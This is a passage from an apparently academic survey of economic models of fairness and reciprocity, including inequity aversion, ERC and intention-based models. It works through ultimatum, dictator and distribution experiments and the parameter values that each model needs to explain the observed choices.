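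Falk and Fischbacher multiply an outcome term by an intention factor. The outcome term is the responder's payoff minus the proposer's, which is 2 − 8 = −6 if the proposer expected acceptance. The intention factor is 1 if the proposer could have given the responder more. Otherwise it equals epsilon, a number between 0 and 1 that varies from person to person. Someone with epsilon = 0 reacts only to deliberate unkindness, while someone with epsilon = 1 reacts to the outcome whether or not the proposer could have avoided it.

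The three models give the following values for the kindness of (8, 2) when the responder thinks that the proposer expected acceptance.

| Model | Alternative (5, 5) | Alternative (10, 0) | No alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabin | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger | −1.5 | +1 | 0 |
| Falk and Fischbacher | −6 | −6 × epsilon | −6 × epsilon |

The scales differ, so only the signs are comparable across rows. When the alternative was (10, 0), the models differ on whether the offer is kind. The students' average rating there, −9.1, is closer to the result from Falk and Fischbacher's model.

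Their model also predicts acceptance rates. A low offer is more unkind the more confident the proposer was that it would be accepted, so in equilibrium a strongly reciprocal responder accepts it only some of the time. Suppose the total is 1 and k is again the strength of reciprocity. The responder then accepts an offer of a fifth of the money with probability 5/(12k) if a better offer was possible and 5/(12k × epsilon) if not, with both probabilities capped at 1.

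If all 45 responders in the mini-ultimatum games were alike, the 56% acceptance rate when (5, 5) was available would imply k = 0.75. The 82% rate with no alternative would imply an epsilon of 0.68, and the 91% rate when the alternative was (10, 0) would imply 0.61. These two values should be equal, but the gap is unremarkable with so few responders. The simple version of the model wrongly predicts the same rejection rate when the alternative was (2, 8) as when it was (5, 5). Falk and Fischbacher address this in an appendix by lowering the intention factor when the proposer could have been more generous only by ending up with less than the responder, because, they argue, nobody can reasonably demand such a sacrifice.

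In the working-paper version of their study, Falk and colleagues concluded that their data are consistent with models that combine intentions with distributional preferences, but not with models that include only one of the two.

### Offers that nobody chose

Another way to remove intentions is to let chance or a computer make the offer. In a 1995 experiment, Sally Blount compared how responders reacted to offers chosen by a human proposer and to offers generated at random. According to Falk and Fischbacher, responders accepted a given offer much more often when it was random, but some still rejected very unequal random offers. A distributional model can account for these rejections but not for the difference between the two conditions, and the reverse is true of a model based only on intentions. With k = 2 and epsilon = 0.2, Falk and Fischbacher's model predicts that the acceptance rate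 for an offer of a tenth of the money rises from 7% to 35% when the offer is random.

Zenkić and colleagues, in *Fairness is based on quality not just quantity*, found a smaller difference in a study of 908 people. The offer was half of €16, in the form of 800 one-cent coins. Responders refused it 17% of the time when it came from a person and 10% when it came from a computer.

Comparisons like these are informative about intentions only if another person receives the rest of the money in both conditions. If a computer keeps it, there may be no other person who would earn more than the responder, so a distributional model would also predict fewer rejections.

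The evidence on punishment is mixed. Cox and colleagues cite several studies that favour distributional models, although they judge that most of the evidence supports reciprocity. They also cite an experiment in which James Cox and Cary Deck used control treatments to separate reciprocity from distributional preferences. Cox and Deck found no significant punishment of unkindness in the game with the (5, 5) alternative when a double-blind procedure hid the players' choices from the experimenters.

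### Simpler models of reciprocity

Equilibrium models with beliefs about beliefs are hard to apply, and many games have several equilibria. In David Levine's 1998 model, people respond to what kind of person they think the other is. As Cox and colleagues set it out, with different symbols, utility is

U = x + [(a + w × b)/(1 + w)] × y,

where x and y are one's own and the other's payoff, a is one's own altruism and b is one's estimate of the other's. Both lie between −1 and 1, and negative values mean spite. The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how much the other's character matters.

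Accepting (8, 2) is worse than rejecting it if the term in square brackets is below −0.25. With a = 0 and w = 1, this happens when b is below −0.5. A proposer who chooses (8, 2) over (5, 5) looks more selfish or spiteful than one who chooses it over (10, 0), and a random offer gives no information about anyone's character. The model can therefore explain the pattern in both kinds of experiment without referring to intentions. The same choices might come from a wish to punish an unkind act or from dislike of an unkind person.

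A weakness of the model is that a responder with a = 0 never rejects an offer from someone they consider merely selfish, since b is then zero. Responders reject only if they are spiteful themselves or believe the proposer is. Rotemberg, in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, instead assumes that people become angry with anyone who falls short of a minimum level of altruism, and argues that this fits the experiments with more plausible parameter values.

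In Charness and Rabin's model, theta is the amount by which both welfare weights fall when the other person has misbehaved, so sigma becomes sigma − theta. A responder with sigma = 0 and theta = 0.5 puts a weight of −0.5 on a misbehaving proposer's payoff, and gets the same utility from accepting (8, 2) as an inequity-averse responder with alpha = 0.5. If every proposer in the data has misbehaved, the data can therefore identify only the difference sigma − theta.

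Adding a game in which the proposer has behaved well helps only if the researcher knows what counts as misbehaviour. Charness and Rabin acknowledge that their basic model does not fully specify this. Suppose that choosing (8, 2) over (5, 5) is misbehaviour, that choosing it over (10, 0) is not, and that all responders are alike. Under the logit choice rule, the rejection rates of 44% and 9% then imply a theta of about 0.30 if sigma is zero, or 0.39 if sigma is 0.1. Responses to other offer sizes could show which estimate is right. But if the researcher counts both choices as misbehaviour, no value of theta can explain why the rates differ.

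### What counts as neutral

All these models except Levine's need a standard that separates fair from unfair treatment. Rabin's model and Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model both use the midpoint of what the other person could have given, Falk and Fischbacher's uses equality, and Charness and Rabin's basic model leaves the judgement to the researcher. People's choices do not reveal this standard directly.

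Cox and colleagues tried to estimate it. In their model, the weight that a responder puts on the proposer's payoff is

general benevolence + a × (amount offered − neutral amount),

where a is the strength of reciprocity. With a = 0.2, a responder with no general benevolence and a neutral amount of 3 has a weight of 0.2 × (amount offered − 3). A responder with a general benevolence of 0.2 and a neutral amount of 4 has the same weight at every offer. The responses therefore cannot identify benevolence and the neutral amount separately, and Cox and colleagues folded the two into a single number.

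In the mini-ultimatum games, they estimated the neutral amount at 2.50 when the alternative was (5, 5) and 1.31 when it was (10, 0), a statistically significant difference. Their model matched the rejection rates of (8, 2) almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because each of the four games had its own neutral amount. They interpreted the difference in neutral amounts as a change in what responders felt entitled to. But given their estimate of a, responders would have made the same choices if their sense of entitlement had stayed the same and their general benevolence had been about 1.5 lower when (5, 5) was available.

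## Why different models can explain the same choices

Inequity aversion, ERC and a wish to retaliate can all explain why a responder refuses (8, 2), so we can infer little about the responder's motive from a refusal.

### What one refusal reveals

Under inequity aversion, accepting is worth 2 − 6 × alpha and refusing is worth 0, so the responder refuses if alpha is above 1/3. Fehr and Schmidt's general rule is that a responder refuses any share of the money below alpha/(1 + 2 × alpha). This cut-off is one fifth when alpha is 1/3 and approaches one half as alpha grows.

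In Charness and Rabin's model, suppose that offering $2 out of $10 counts as misbehaviour, so that the weight on the proposer's payoff is sigma − theta. Accepting is then worth

8 × (sigma − theta) + 2 × (1 − sigma + theta) = 2 − 6 × (theta − sigma),

and refusing is again worth 0. The responder refuses if theta − sigma is above 1/3.

This is the same condition as before, with theta − sigma in place of alpha. An envious responder with sigma = −0.5 and theta = 0 gets a utility of −1 from accepting. So does a responder with sigma = 0 and theta = 0.5, who cares about the proposer's payoff only after a stingy offer, and one with sigma = 0.2 and theta = 0.7, who normally wishes the proposer well. Under the logit choice rule, all three refuse with the same probability at any given lambda.

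Responses to other offers below half cannot separate envy from retaliation either, as long as all of these offers count as misbehaviour. Accepting an offer of m dollars is worth m − (theta − sigma) × (10 − 2 × m), so even a very large sample of these responses can identify only the difference between theta and sigma.

The ERC threshold depends on the functional form. One option is the quadratic penalty that *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) uses to include ERC among its candidate models. With own payoff added, utility is

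U = x − b × (s − 1/2)²,

where s is the responder's share of the total and b, measured in dollars, is the strength of their concern about it. Accepting (8, 2) is worth 2 − b × 0.3² = 2 − 0.09 × b. Refusing is worth 0, since the share then counts as one half. The responder refuses if b is above about 22.

The same calculation gives a threshold for each offer out of $10:

| Offer | Refuses if alpha is above | Refuses if theta − sigma is above | Refuses if b is above |
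|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 6.25 |
| $2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 22.2 |
| $3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 75 |
| $4 | 2 | 2 | 400 |

A responder who refuses $2 and accepts $3 could have an alpha between 0.33 and 0.75, a theta − sigma in the same range, or a b between 22 and 75. All three models fit anyone who refuses offers below some minimum and accepts the rest, as long as that minimum is no more than half the total.

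Quadratic ERC and inequity aversion make different predictions once choices are noisy. Accepting $2 is worth −1 under both ERC with b = 33.3 and inequity aversion with alpha = 0.5. But accepting $3 is worth 1.67 under ERC and 1 under inequity aversion, so with lambda = 1 the acceptance rates are 84% and 73%. A researcher could detect this difference with a few hundred responses, but would be testing the curvature of the penalty more than the motive. When the total is always $10, the gap is 10 × (1 − 2 × s), so a penalty on the share s that is nearly linear below one half produces nearly the same utilities as a penalty on the gap. Fehr and Charness therefore treat the piecewise linear model as an approximation to ERC for two players.

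The list of candidate motives is still growing. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) studies why people refuse offers in the ultimatum game, and allows for a moral concern separate from the dislike of getting less than the other player.

### Dividing a fixed sum

In a dictator game with $10 to divide, a dictator who keeps x dollars leaves the recipient y = 10 − x. Substituting this into any distributional utility function leaves a function of x alone. The choices can therefore reveal at most how the dictator ranks the values of x from $0 to $10. If people always choose their best option, two models that rank these values the same way are observationally equivalent in this game.

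Consider an inequity-averse dictator with alpha = 1 and beta = 0.6. A second dictator cares about the lowest payoff and the total, with gamma = 0.75 and delta = 2/3 in Charness and Rabin's version for groups, which gives sigma = 0.2 and rho = 0.6. As long as they keep at least half, both have the utility

0.6 × (10 − x) + 0.4 × x = 6 − 0.2 × x,

so both want to keep as little as possible within that range. Neither wants to keep less than half, because below $5 the first dictator's utility is 3 × x − 10 and the second's is 2 + 0.6 × x, and both of these rise with x. Both dictators choose (5, 5). One does it to close the gap, and the other does it because the recipient would otherwise be the worse-off person. The second dictator's concern for the total has no effect, since every division adds up to $10. The two would differ only in how often they gave away more than half by mistake, and Fehr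 and Schmidt note that such gifts are practically never observed.

In a 1994 experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 20% of dictators gave nothing, 20% gave half and 60% gave something in between. To allow for the 60%, Fehr and Schmidt suggested letting the dislike of being ahead increase more than proportionally with the lead, but this makes the models harder to tell apart. Suppose the penalty is (x − y)²/16. The dictator's utility is then x − 0.25 × (x − 5)², and the best gift is $3. Quadratic ERC with b = 25 gives the same expression.

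Fehr and Schmidt did see a difference between the models in this game. Under ERC, the penalty for a very small departure from equality is almost zero, so a dictator who values money never gives exactly half. In the quadratic version, the ideal gift is 5 − 50/b dollars when b is above 10, which is always less than $5. But if dictators can give only whole dollars, anyone with b above 100 prefers giving $5 to giving $4. An even split is therefore evidence against ERC only if dictators could have kept slightly more than half.

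When the price of giving varies, the two payoffs no longer have a fixed relationship. In an earlier experiment, where each dollar given up was worth $1 to the recipient, the average gift was $1. Cox and Sadiraj found an average gift of $3.60 when each dollar given up was worth $3 to the recipient.

### The confound in the classic games

Charness and Rabin argued that a similar problem affects most of the evidence that inspired models of inequity aversion. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

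1. When people in the classic games pay to lower someone else's payoff, they also narrow the gap between them. The games offer no plausible way to do costly harm that widens it.
2. People get the chance to do this only after the other person has given them a reason to retaliate.
3. When people make a sacrifice that helps someone else and raises the total, they also narrow the gap, and in these cases they have no reason to retaliate.
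4. Inequity aversion therefore predicts the same departures from selfishness as a model in which people punish unkindness and are otherwise willing to help.
5. A close fit between inequity aversion and these data may only reflect the choice of games, so it is weak evidence that people care about the gap itself.

Some familiar decisions illustrate the pattern:

| Decision | Selfish choice | Unselfish choice | Change in the gap | What the other person did |
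|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responder offered $2 of $10 | (8, 2) | (0, 0) | 6 to 0 | Made a stingy offer |
| Second mover in a prisoner's dilemma | (0, 6) | (4, 4) | 6 to 0 | Cooperated |
| Second mover in the investment game | (5, 25) | (13, 17) | 20 to 4 | Sent $5 |
| Dictator with $10 | (0, 10) | (5, 5) | 10 to 0 | Nothing |

Different models can also explain punishment in public goods games. A free rider earns more than the people who contributed, so a contributor who pays to reduce the free rider's earnings could be trying to narrow that gap or to punish the refusal to contribute.

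Charness and Rabin described these confounds as nearly universal. One exception is a prisoner's dilemma in which the second mover has just seen the first mover defect. The second mover can also defect, which leaves each player with $1, or cooperate, which gives the first mover $6 and the second mover nothing. Cooperating would raise the total from $2 to $6, but it would cost the second mover $1 and widen the gap between the players. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments in which virtually nobody cooperates regardless of what the first mover did. Inequity aversion predicts this, but so does reciprocity, because the first mover has just defected. The exception therefore weakens the third step, but the evidence still doesn't separate the two explanations.

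The argument does not show that inequity aversion is false, and Charness and Rabin did not claim to have conclusively disproved it. They also acknowledged that work on inequity aversion had exposed an error by some earlier authors, including Rabin himself, who had interpreted helpful sacrifices as a response to kindness. People are for the most part just as willing to make these sacrifices when nobody has been kind. Charness and Rabin wanted experimenters to use a wider range of simple games, and ran 29 of their own in which the motives predict different choices.

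### Three causes of equal fit

Two models can fit the same choices equally well because one is a special case of the other, because the games vary too little, or because researchers can adjust the mix of types in the population. These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies.

Some models are special cases of others. Inequity aversion for two people is Charness and Rabin's model with some restrictions on the weights and with theta, which measures retaliation, set to zero. The larger model can therefore always fit at least as well, even if people don't retaliate. Showing that theta differs from zero requires choices made after both good and bad conduct. The problem is worse in models with many motives because their terms overlap. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, for example, the ERC term would be redundant with another term, which compares payoff ratios, if it were not squared.

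Two models can also predict the same choices when neither is a special case of the other, if the experiment varies too little. Inequity aversion with a positive alpha implies a negative sigma, the weight a person puts on the other's payoff when behind. Concern for richer people's welfare implies a positive sigma, so nobody can have both preferences. The two models still predict the same even split in a fixed-sum dictator game, because a dictator who keeps at least half is never behind and sigma does not affect the prediction. Observing more dictators in this game would not distinguish the models. Fehr and Charness call the classic experiments "a poor tool for the precise identification" of social preferences. In their view, estimating distributional preferences requires varying the cost of changing the other person's payoff, both in decisions where one person's gain is the other's loss and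 in decisions where the two payoffs rise or fall together.

Different models can predict the same choices when the mix of parameters in the population is adjustable. To match the evidence from ultimatum games, Fehr and Schmidt supposed that 30% of people have an alpha of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. If responders make no mistakes, this mix implies that 70% refuse $1 or $2 out of $10, 40% refuse $3 and 10% refuse $4. Under quadratic ERC, a population with b equal to 0, 50, 200 and 500 in the same proportions would refuse at exactly the same rates. So would a population of pure retaliators with sigma = 0 and a theta of 0, 0.5, 1 or 4.

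Some mix of types can match any set of refusal rates that falls steadily as offers rise towards half. Refusal rates from ultimatum games that all divide the same total are therefore a weak test of any of these models. Charness and Rabin had the same problem interpreting their results. They found that few participants gave up money to reduce inequality by lowering someone else's payoff, but conceded that this was arguably consistent with Fehr and Schmidt's view that only 40% of people need to be inequity-averse.

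The test is harder to pass if the mix has to stay the same across games. Fehr and Schmidt applied their mix to public goods games, using a similar distribution in which 40% of people have a beta of 0.6 and the rest have 0.25 or less. In a typical four-player game without punishment, cooperation requires all four players to have the high value, which happens in 2.6% of groups. In the experiments they reviewed, 73% of people contributed nothing in the final round. When players can punish each other, the mix implies that 61% of groups can sustain full cooperation, and about 80% of people cooperated fully in the experiment they compared it with. Fehr and Schmidt called this test crude and suggested having the same people play several games. Critics later disputed the calibration.

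A better calibration would not remove the confound. A population of retaliators might also pass this test, because the free riders whom contributors punish have both earned more than the contributors and treated them unfairly.

### When a proxy is good enough

Someone who only wants to predict behaviour might not mind this ambiguity. Fehr and Schmidt argued along these lines, noting that their model does not specify why alpha and beta are positive and accepting that the parameters might stand in for a concern about intentions. People usually judge intentions by how equitable the results are, so someone who wants to punish bad intentions will act as if they dislike being behind. Fehr and Schmidt's model is also easier to use than explicit models of intentions. Rabin's, for instance, covers only two players, so it cannot handle markets or larger public goods games.

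This defence works when being behind and being mistreated are linked in the new situation as they were in the original data. A researcher who has estimated theta − sigma from stingy offers can then predict responses to other stingy offers without knowing either parameter. If the link changes, the prediction can be badly wrong. Suppose a responder has sigma = 0, theta = 0.5 and lambda = 1, and the researcher has described them as inequity-averse with alpha = 0.5. When a random device offers (8, 2), the researcher predicts a refusal rate of 73%, but the actual rate is 12% because nobody has misbehaved.

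Fehr and Schmidt recognised this limit, concluding from Blount's experiment that the parameters differ between offers from a person and offers from a random device. They still expected the parameters to be constant across games in which people make the offers deliberately. The mini-ultimatum experiments contradict this, because refusals of (8, 2) depended on what else the proposer could have offered. For the proxy to work, the alternatives the proposer turned down must also be similar.

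Pooled estimates point to the same problem. According to Fehr and Charness, Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis implies an average alpha of 0.73 in strategic games, where people may see each other as opponents, and 0.27 in dictator games. The studies involved different people and tasks, so retaliation may not account for the whole difference. But the choice of estimate changes the prediction for an (8, 2) division that nobody proposed. A person with an alpha of 0.73 would refuse it, while one with an alpha of 0.27 would take the $2.

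## Experiments designed to tell the models apart

Charness and Rabin gave this choice to 36 people in Berkeley. Each person chose between (800, 200) and (0, 0), in units worth one cent, and no other player had made an offer. All 36 chose (800, 200), which gave them 200 units each. The distribution of alpha that Fehr and Schmidt derived from ultimatum games implies that 70% would have chosen (0, 0).

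With no proposer, nobody had a reason to retaliate. A test that tells the models apart needs a control like this, which removes one motive. It also needs options that the remaining models rank differently. This game lacks them, because a selfish person and someone who cares about the other person's welfare both take the 200.

Adding a third option is sometimes enough to tell the models apart. Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, compared inequality aversion with concern for the total and concern for the lowest payoff. They give the example of a person who has 8, while two others have 9 and 4, and who can switch to 8 for everyone. All three motives favour the switch, because it removes the inequality, raises the total from 21 to 24 and raises the lowest payoff from 4 to 8. Suppose a third option gives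 the decider 10 and the others 11 and 9. Everyone gets more than 8, so of the three motives, only inequality aversion could lead the decider to choose 8 for everyone. Choosing the 10 does not rule out inequality aversion, however. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, the decider prefers 8 for everyone only if alpha + beta is above 4, so a mildly inequity-averse person would also take the 10.

### Charness and Rabin's simple games

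Charness and Rabin ran 29 games in Barcelona and Berkeley, in which 467 participants made 1,697 decisions. Each participant made between two and eight decisions and was paid for one or two of them, drawn at random. The table lists the two-person dictator games and the parameter values at which each model favours the second option.

| First or second option | People | Chose the second | Inequity aversion favours it if | Concern for welfare favours it if |
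|---|---|---|---|---|
| (400, 400) or (750, 400) | 26 | 69% | never, if alpha > 0 | sigma > 0 |
| (400, 400) or (750, 375) | 80 | 49% | never | sigma > 0.07 |
| (800, 200) or (0, 0) | 36 | 0% | alpha > 0.33 | never |
| (300, 600) or (700, 500) | 36 | 33% | never | 3 × rho + 2 × sigma > 1 |
| (200, 700) or (600, 600) | 22 | 73% | beta > 0.2 | rho > 0.2 |
| (0, 800) or (400, 400) | 32 | 22% | beta > 0.5 | rho > 0.5 |

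About half of the deciders gave up 25 to raise a richer person's payoff from 400 to 750, which no inequity-averse person would do. A third chose (700, 500) over (300, 600). No one who meets Fehr and Schmidt's restrictions would make that choice, because they dislike being behind by 200 too much relative to being ahead by 300. The last two rows cannot separate the models, since beta and rho are the same parameter.

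The first row contains the best evidence for inequity aversion. About a third of deciders refused the other person a gain that would have cost them nothing. Some of them may have been competitive. In an experiment by Charness and Brit Grosskopf that Charness and Rabin cite, about 33% of people chose (600, 600) over (900, 600), but 11% also chose (400, 600) over (600, 600), as only a competitive person would. So perhaps a third of those who refuse the free gain are competitive. Fewer people refuse when refusing costs them something. Only 12% chose (600, 600) over (1200, 625), while 67% chose (1200, 600) over (625, 625).

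Charness and Rabin also counted how many of the 232 dictator decisions each motive could explain. Concern for welfare could explain 97%, difference aversion 75% and selfishness 68%. These figures favour any model that often permits both options. When a model permitted only one option, concern for welfare correctly predicted 54 of 62 decisions, difference aversion 49 of 106 and selfishness 132 of 206.

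In other games, the decider faced the same options after the other player had moved. The move was generous if the other player gave up a large payoff, such as (750, 0), to let the decider choose, and selfish if they gave up an equal split, such as (550, 550), in the hope of getting more. Where several figures are given, each comes from a separate group of participants.

| Choice | No earlier move | After a generous move | After a selfish move |
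|---|---|---|---|
| (750, 375) over (400, 400) | 48%, 50% | 38%, 38%, 39% | 7%, 18% |
| (750, 400) over (400, 400) | 69% | 94% | 67% |
| (0, 0) over (800, 200) | 0% | not run | 9%, 12% |

A distributional model predicts the same rate across each row. In the first row, the other player's generosity did not make people more willing to pay to help, but selfishness made them much less willing. Charness and Rabin call this drop "concern withdrawal."

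Deciders in two three-person games showed a stronger wish to punish. Each decider got 400 either way and chose which of two other players would get 1,200 and which would get 100 or 200. One of those two had turned down an outcome that gave all three players 800. Of the 36 deciders, 30 gave that player the low payoff, including 12 of the 15 who had to reduce the lowest payoff from 200 to 100 to do so.

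Costly punishment was rare, however. Only 6 of 58 people chose (0, 0) over (800, 200) after a selfish move, whereas 44% of responders in the mini-ultimatum games refused (8, 2) when the proposer could have offered (5, 5). Charness and Rabin concede that this weakens their control. If few people refuse even when provoked, finding no refusals without provocation is only limited evidence that people refuse ultimatums to retaliate. They wondered whether their presentation had obscured the ultimatum, but noted that similar designs had produced more refusals.

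To summarise the data, Charness and Rabin fitted their model with a logit choice rule to 903 decisions:

| Model | rho | sigma | theta | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | 0 | 0 | 0 | −593.4 |
| Concern for poorer people only | 0.422 | 0 | 0 | −527.9 |
| Distributional | 0.423 | −0.014 | 0 | −527.7 |
| With reciprocity | 0.424 | 0.023 | 0.111 | −523.1 |

Theta has a minus sign in their table, but it is clear from their discussion that the welfare weight falls after misbehaviour. Neither estimate of sigma differs significantly from zero. Most of the improvement in fit over the selfish model comes from rho, and adding theta also improves it significantly.

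With the estimated precision of about 0.015 per unit, the full model predicts that 4% of people choose (0, 0) over (800, 200) without provocation and 10% after it, close to the observed 0% and 10%. It underpredicts concern withdrawal. The predicted share choosing (750, 375) falls from 44% to 30% after a selfish move, while the observed share fell from 49% to 11%.

Sigma can be near zero even though half of the deciders paid to help someone richer, because the regression gives everyone the same utility function and people with positive and negative weights offset each other. A cost of 25 is also small enough in the model for noise to outweigh it. Charness and Rabin warn that the regression is a poor guide to how common each preference is, and that the estimates depend on which games they chose. On average, their games also required a larger sacrifice to reduce differences than to promote welfare,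 so the low rate of difference-reducing choices is less informative.

### Changing the price of giving

Andreoni and Miller's dictator games varied the price of giving. Suppose each dollar given up is worth p dollars to the recipient. An inequity-averse dictator who is ahead gives if

beta > 1/(1 + p),

and a dictator who cares about welfare gives if rho > 1/(1 + p). These conditions are identical, so varying the price reveals how strongly people feel about being ahead but not why. The models part company once the payoffs are equal. The inequity-averse dictator stops there, while the other continues if sigma > 1/(1 + p). Only gifts that leave the recipient richer can therefore separate the two.

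According to Charness and Rabin, many of Andreoni and Miller's dictators gave to people who were already getting more. Andreoni and Miller interpreted choosing equal payoffs as a sign of concern for welfare, but that choice fits inequity aversion equally well. Their consistency check cannot distinguish the two motives, because an inequity-averse person with stable preferences would pass it too.

In Cox and Sadiraj's dictator game, both people started with $10 and the dictator could only give, so any gift left the recipient with more than the dictator. Of 30 dictators, 19 gave. Cox and Sadiraj then ran a version that also let dictators take up to $5, with each dollar taken worth only $1. Of 32 dictators, 22 took money, including 18 who took the full $5, and only three gave any.

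A stable utility function can explain this reversal, even though it resembles the one in List's experiment. Most people here took money, unlike List's dictators, and they may have preferred taking to giving. A person with CES altruism (a = 0.7, c close to zero) would send $1 in the first version, where giving is cheap, and take $4 in the second. The gifts in the first version therefore show that people will accept having less than the other person when helping is cheap, which counts against inequity aversion, but they do not show that people put others first.

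Two further experiments tested the many-person form of concern for welfare, in which people value the minimum payoff and the total. Dictators in groups of four chose among three divisions that left their own payoff unchanged. When the minimum payoff was also fixed, neither this model nor inequity aversion predicted most choices. Of 33 dictators, 5 chose the division with the highest total, 5 chose the one that inequity aversion predicts, and 23 chose the one in between. When the total was fixed instead, 28 of 32 chose the division that Fehr-Schmidt inequity aversion predicts, and 2 chose the one with the highest minimum payoff. ERC is consistent with any choice in that game.

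Cox and Sadiraj proposed a model that combines CES altruism with a weight that depends on who is ahead. It accommodates 28 of the 33 choices in the first of these experiments and 28 of the 32 in the second. Because they developed it in response to these data, the good fit is weaker support than a successful prediction would be. Like CES altruism, the model cannot explain refusals in the ultimatum game unless it is extended to include intentions.

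### Dividing money among three people

The easiest way to test ERC is to hold the decider's share fixed. In one of Charness and Rabin's games, the decider could take 600 and leave the other two with 900 and 300, or choose 575 for everyone. The decider's share is one third in both cases, so ERC predicts that the decider will take the 600. But 13 of 24 people gave up 25 to equalise the payoffs. Concern for the lowest payoff can explain this, and so can Fehr-Schmidt inequity aversion if alpha + beta is above one sixth.

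Engelmann and Strobel tried to separate those two explanations in 13 treatments with 586 students in introductory economics courses in Berlin. Each student chose one of three ways to divide money among three people. In the five treatments below, the decider's payoff was the same in every division. Payoffs are in German marks, and the table leaves out the intermediate option.

| Decider gets | Others get under A | Models favouring A | Chose A | Others get under C | Models favouring C | Chose C |
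|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 8.2 and 4.6 | Fehr-Schmidt, total, lowest payoff | 84% | 9.4 and 2.6 | ERC | 6% |
| 6.4 | 9.4 and 2.6 | ERC, total | 40% | 7.4 and 3.8 | Fehr-Schmidt, lowest payoff | 37% |
| 8 | 16 and 5 | Total, lowest payoff | 70% | 10 and 1 | Fehr-Schmidt | 3% |
| 12 | 11 and 2 | Fehr-Schmidt, ERC, total | 27% | 5 and 4 | Lowest payoff | 53% |
| 4 | 14 and 5 | Total | 60% | 8 and 7 | Fehr-Schmidt, ERC | 33% |

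Across the first two rows, the Fehr-Schmidt model correctly predicted 60% of choices and ERC 23%. But the Fehr-Schmidt option in those rows also has the highest minimum payoff. When the two differ, as in the third and fourth rows, people mostly favour the higher minimum. In a variant of the third game, the Fehr-Schmidt option was the most profitable for the decider, paying 9 marks compared with 7 for option A. Only 3 of 30 people chose it, while 23 chose option A, giving up 2 marks so that both of the others would get more.

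Engelmann and Strobel also pooled the choices in a logit regression. The total payoff and the lowest payoff had significant effects, but the two Fehr-Schmidt terms did not. When they left out the lowest payoff, a combined measure of Fehr-Schmidt inequality became highly significant, which suggests that this measure reflected concern for the worst-off rather than inequity aversion.

Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, objected that this regression could not separate the motives it was meant to compare. With three people, the total payoff minus three times the decider's own payoff always equals the amounts by which others are ahead of the decider minus the amounts by which others are behind. Any three of these variables therefore determine the fourth, so the regression has to leave one out. Engelmann and Strobel left out the decider's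 own payoff. Fehr and colleagues report that the total would have had no significant effect if the regression had instead left out the amounts by which others are behind. More data of the same kind would not show which version is right.

Their main objection concerned the participants. Economics students may value a high total more than other people do, either because of who chooses the subject or because of what they learn in it. Fehr and colleagues repeated the game in the last row of the table with several groups:

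| Group | People | Chose the highest total | Chose the most equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics students, Munich | 109 | 58% | 28% |
| Other students, Munich | 83 | 25% | 54% |
| Economics students, Zurich | 58 | 53% | 31% |
| Other students, Zurich | 36 | 22% | 56% |
| Other students and bank employees, Zurich | 162 | 33% | 52% |

In the two games that Fehr and colleagues repeated, economics students were about 25 percentage points less likely to choose the most equal division, and women were about 10 points more likely to choose it. Political attitudes made no detectable difference. Economics students who had first played an ultimatum game were 15 points less likely to choose the highest total in the game that followed. The researchers suggest that people are less charitable once they see each other as opponents.

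These results undermine any claim that most people prefer a higher total to more equality. They are less decisive about inequity aversion, because people could choose the equal option for other reasons. It raises the payoff of the poorer of the other two people from 5 to 7, which appeals to someone who wants to help the worse-off, and it cuts the others' combined payoff from 19 to 15, which a competitive person would like. Fehr and colleagues regard the game as a clean test because the lowest payoff is always the decider's own 4 marks, but that does not rule out either motive.

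### Moral rules and wording

People might also refuse low offers because they think it is the right thing to do, regardless of how they feel about the payoffs. In *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game*, Capraro (2018) asked 176 people what minimum offer it was morally right to accept, and 72% said half.

To test whether this belief affects behaviour, Capraro had 575 people play the ultimatum game for 10 cents and make a separate choice between two divisions of money among three people. One gave everyone 13 cents. The other gave the decider 15 cents and the other two people 23 and 13. The instructions presented the equal division as the nice choice to some participants and the unequal division as the nice choice to the rest. A person who wants to do the right thing should follow the label, while an inequity-averse or selfish person should ignore it.

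People who chose the equal division demanded more in the ultimatum game than people who chose the unequal one. The averages were 41% and 35% when the equal division was labelled the nice choice, and 38% and 34% when it was not. Those who chose the unequal division demanded about the same under both labels, although they should have included people following the label only when the equal division was not the nice choice. Capraro inferred that people who follow the label demand no more than selfish people do, and that inequity aversion drives refusals. This inference assumes that everyone has one of three motives and keeps it in both games. The design also cannot distinguish inequity aversion from spite.

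The wording of the ultimatum game affects refusals. In the experiment where responders refused less often when refusing was labelled as reducing the proposer's payoff, Capraro reports that people also judged refusing more morally wrong under that label. This suggests that moral judgements influence some refusals, though Capraro acknowledges that special wording may make those judgements more prominent.

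*Social preferences or moral concerns* takes a different approach and builds a moral concern into the utility function. Besides alpha and beta, people have a parameter kappa, the weight they put on what they would earn if the other player used the same strategy as they do. Someone who refuses offers as low as their own would earn nothing against a copy of themselves, and kappa measures how much this bothers them. If people value money linearly and offer at least as much as they demand, they refuse any share below

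alpha/(1 − kappa + 2 × alpha).

When kappa is zero, this is Fehr and Schmidt's cut-off. When alpha is zero, the responder accepts every offer, so moral concern alone never produces a refusal in this model and only strengthens the effect of disliking being behind. A responder with alpha = 0.5 and kappa = 0.5 refuses anything below one third, as does a responder with alpha = 1 and no moral concern. Refusals therefore identify only the ratio of alpha to 1 − kappa. Dictator games can help separate the two, because alpha has no effect on gifts below half, while kappa raises gifts if money is worth less the more one has.

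The study's estimates come from an earlier laboratory experiment by van Leeuwen and Alger, in which 136 participants in Tilburg each played 18 prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and small ultimatum games. Treating 96 of these people as one average person gives an alpha of 0.14, a beta of −0.01 and a kappa of 0.22. The individual estimates imply that participants would, on average, refuse offers below 3% of the money, whereas participants in an earlier ultimatum experiment demanded 33%. The study treats these predictions as qualitative and notes that 81% of the Tilburg participants accepted even a split of 85 to 15.

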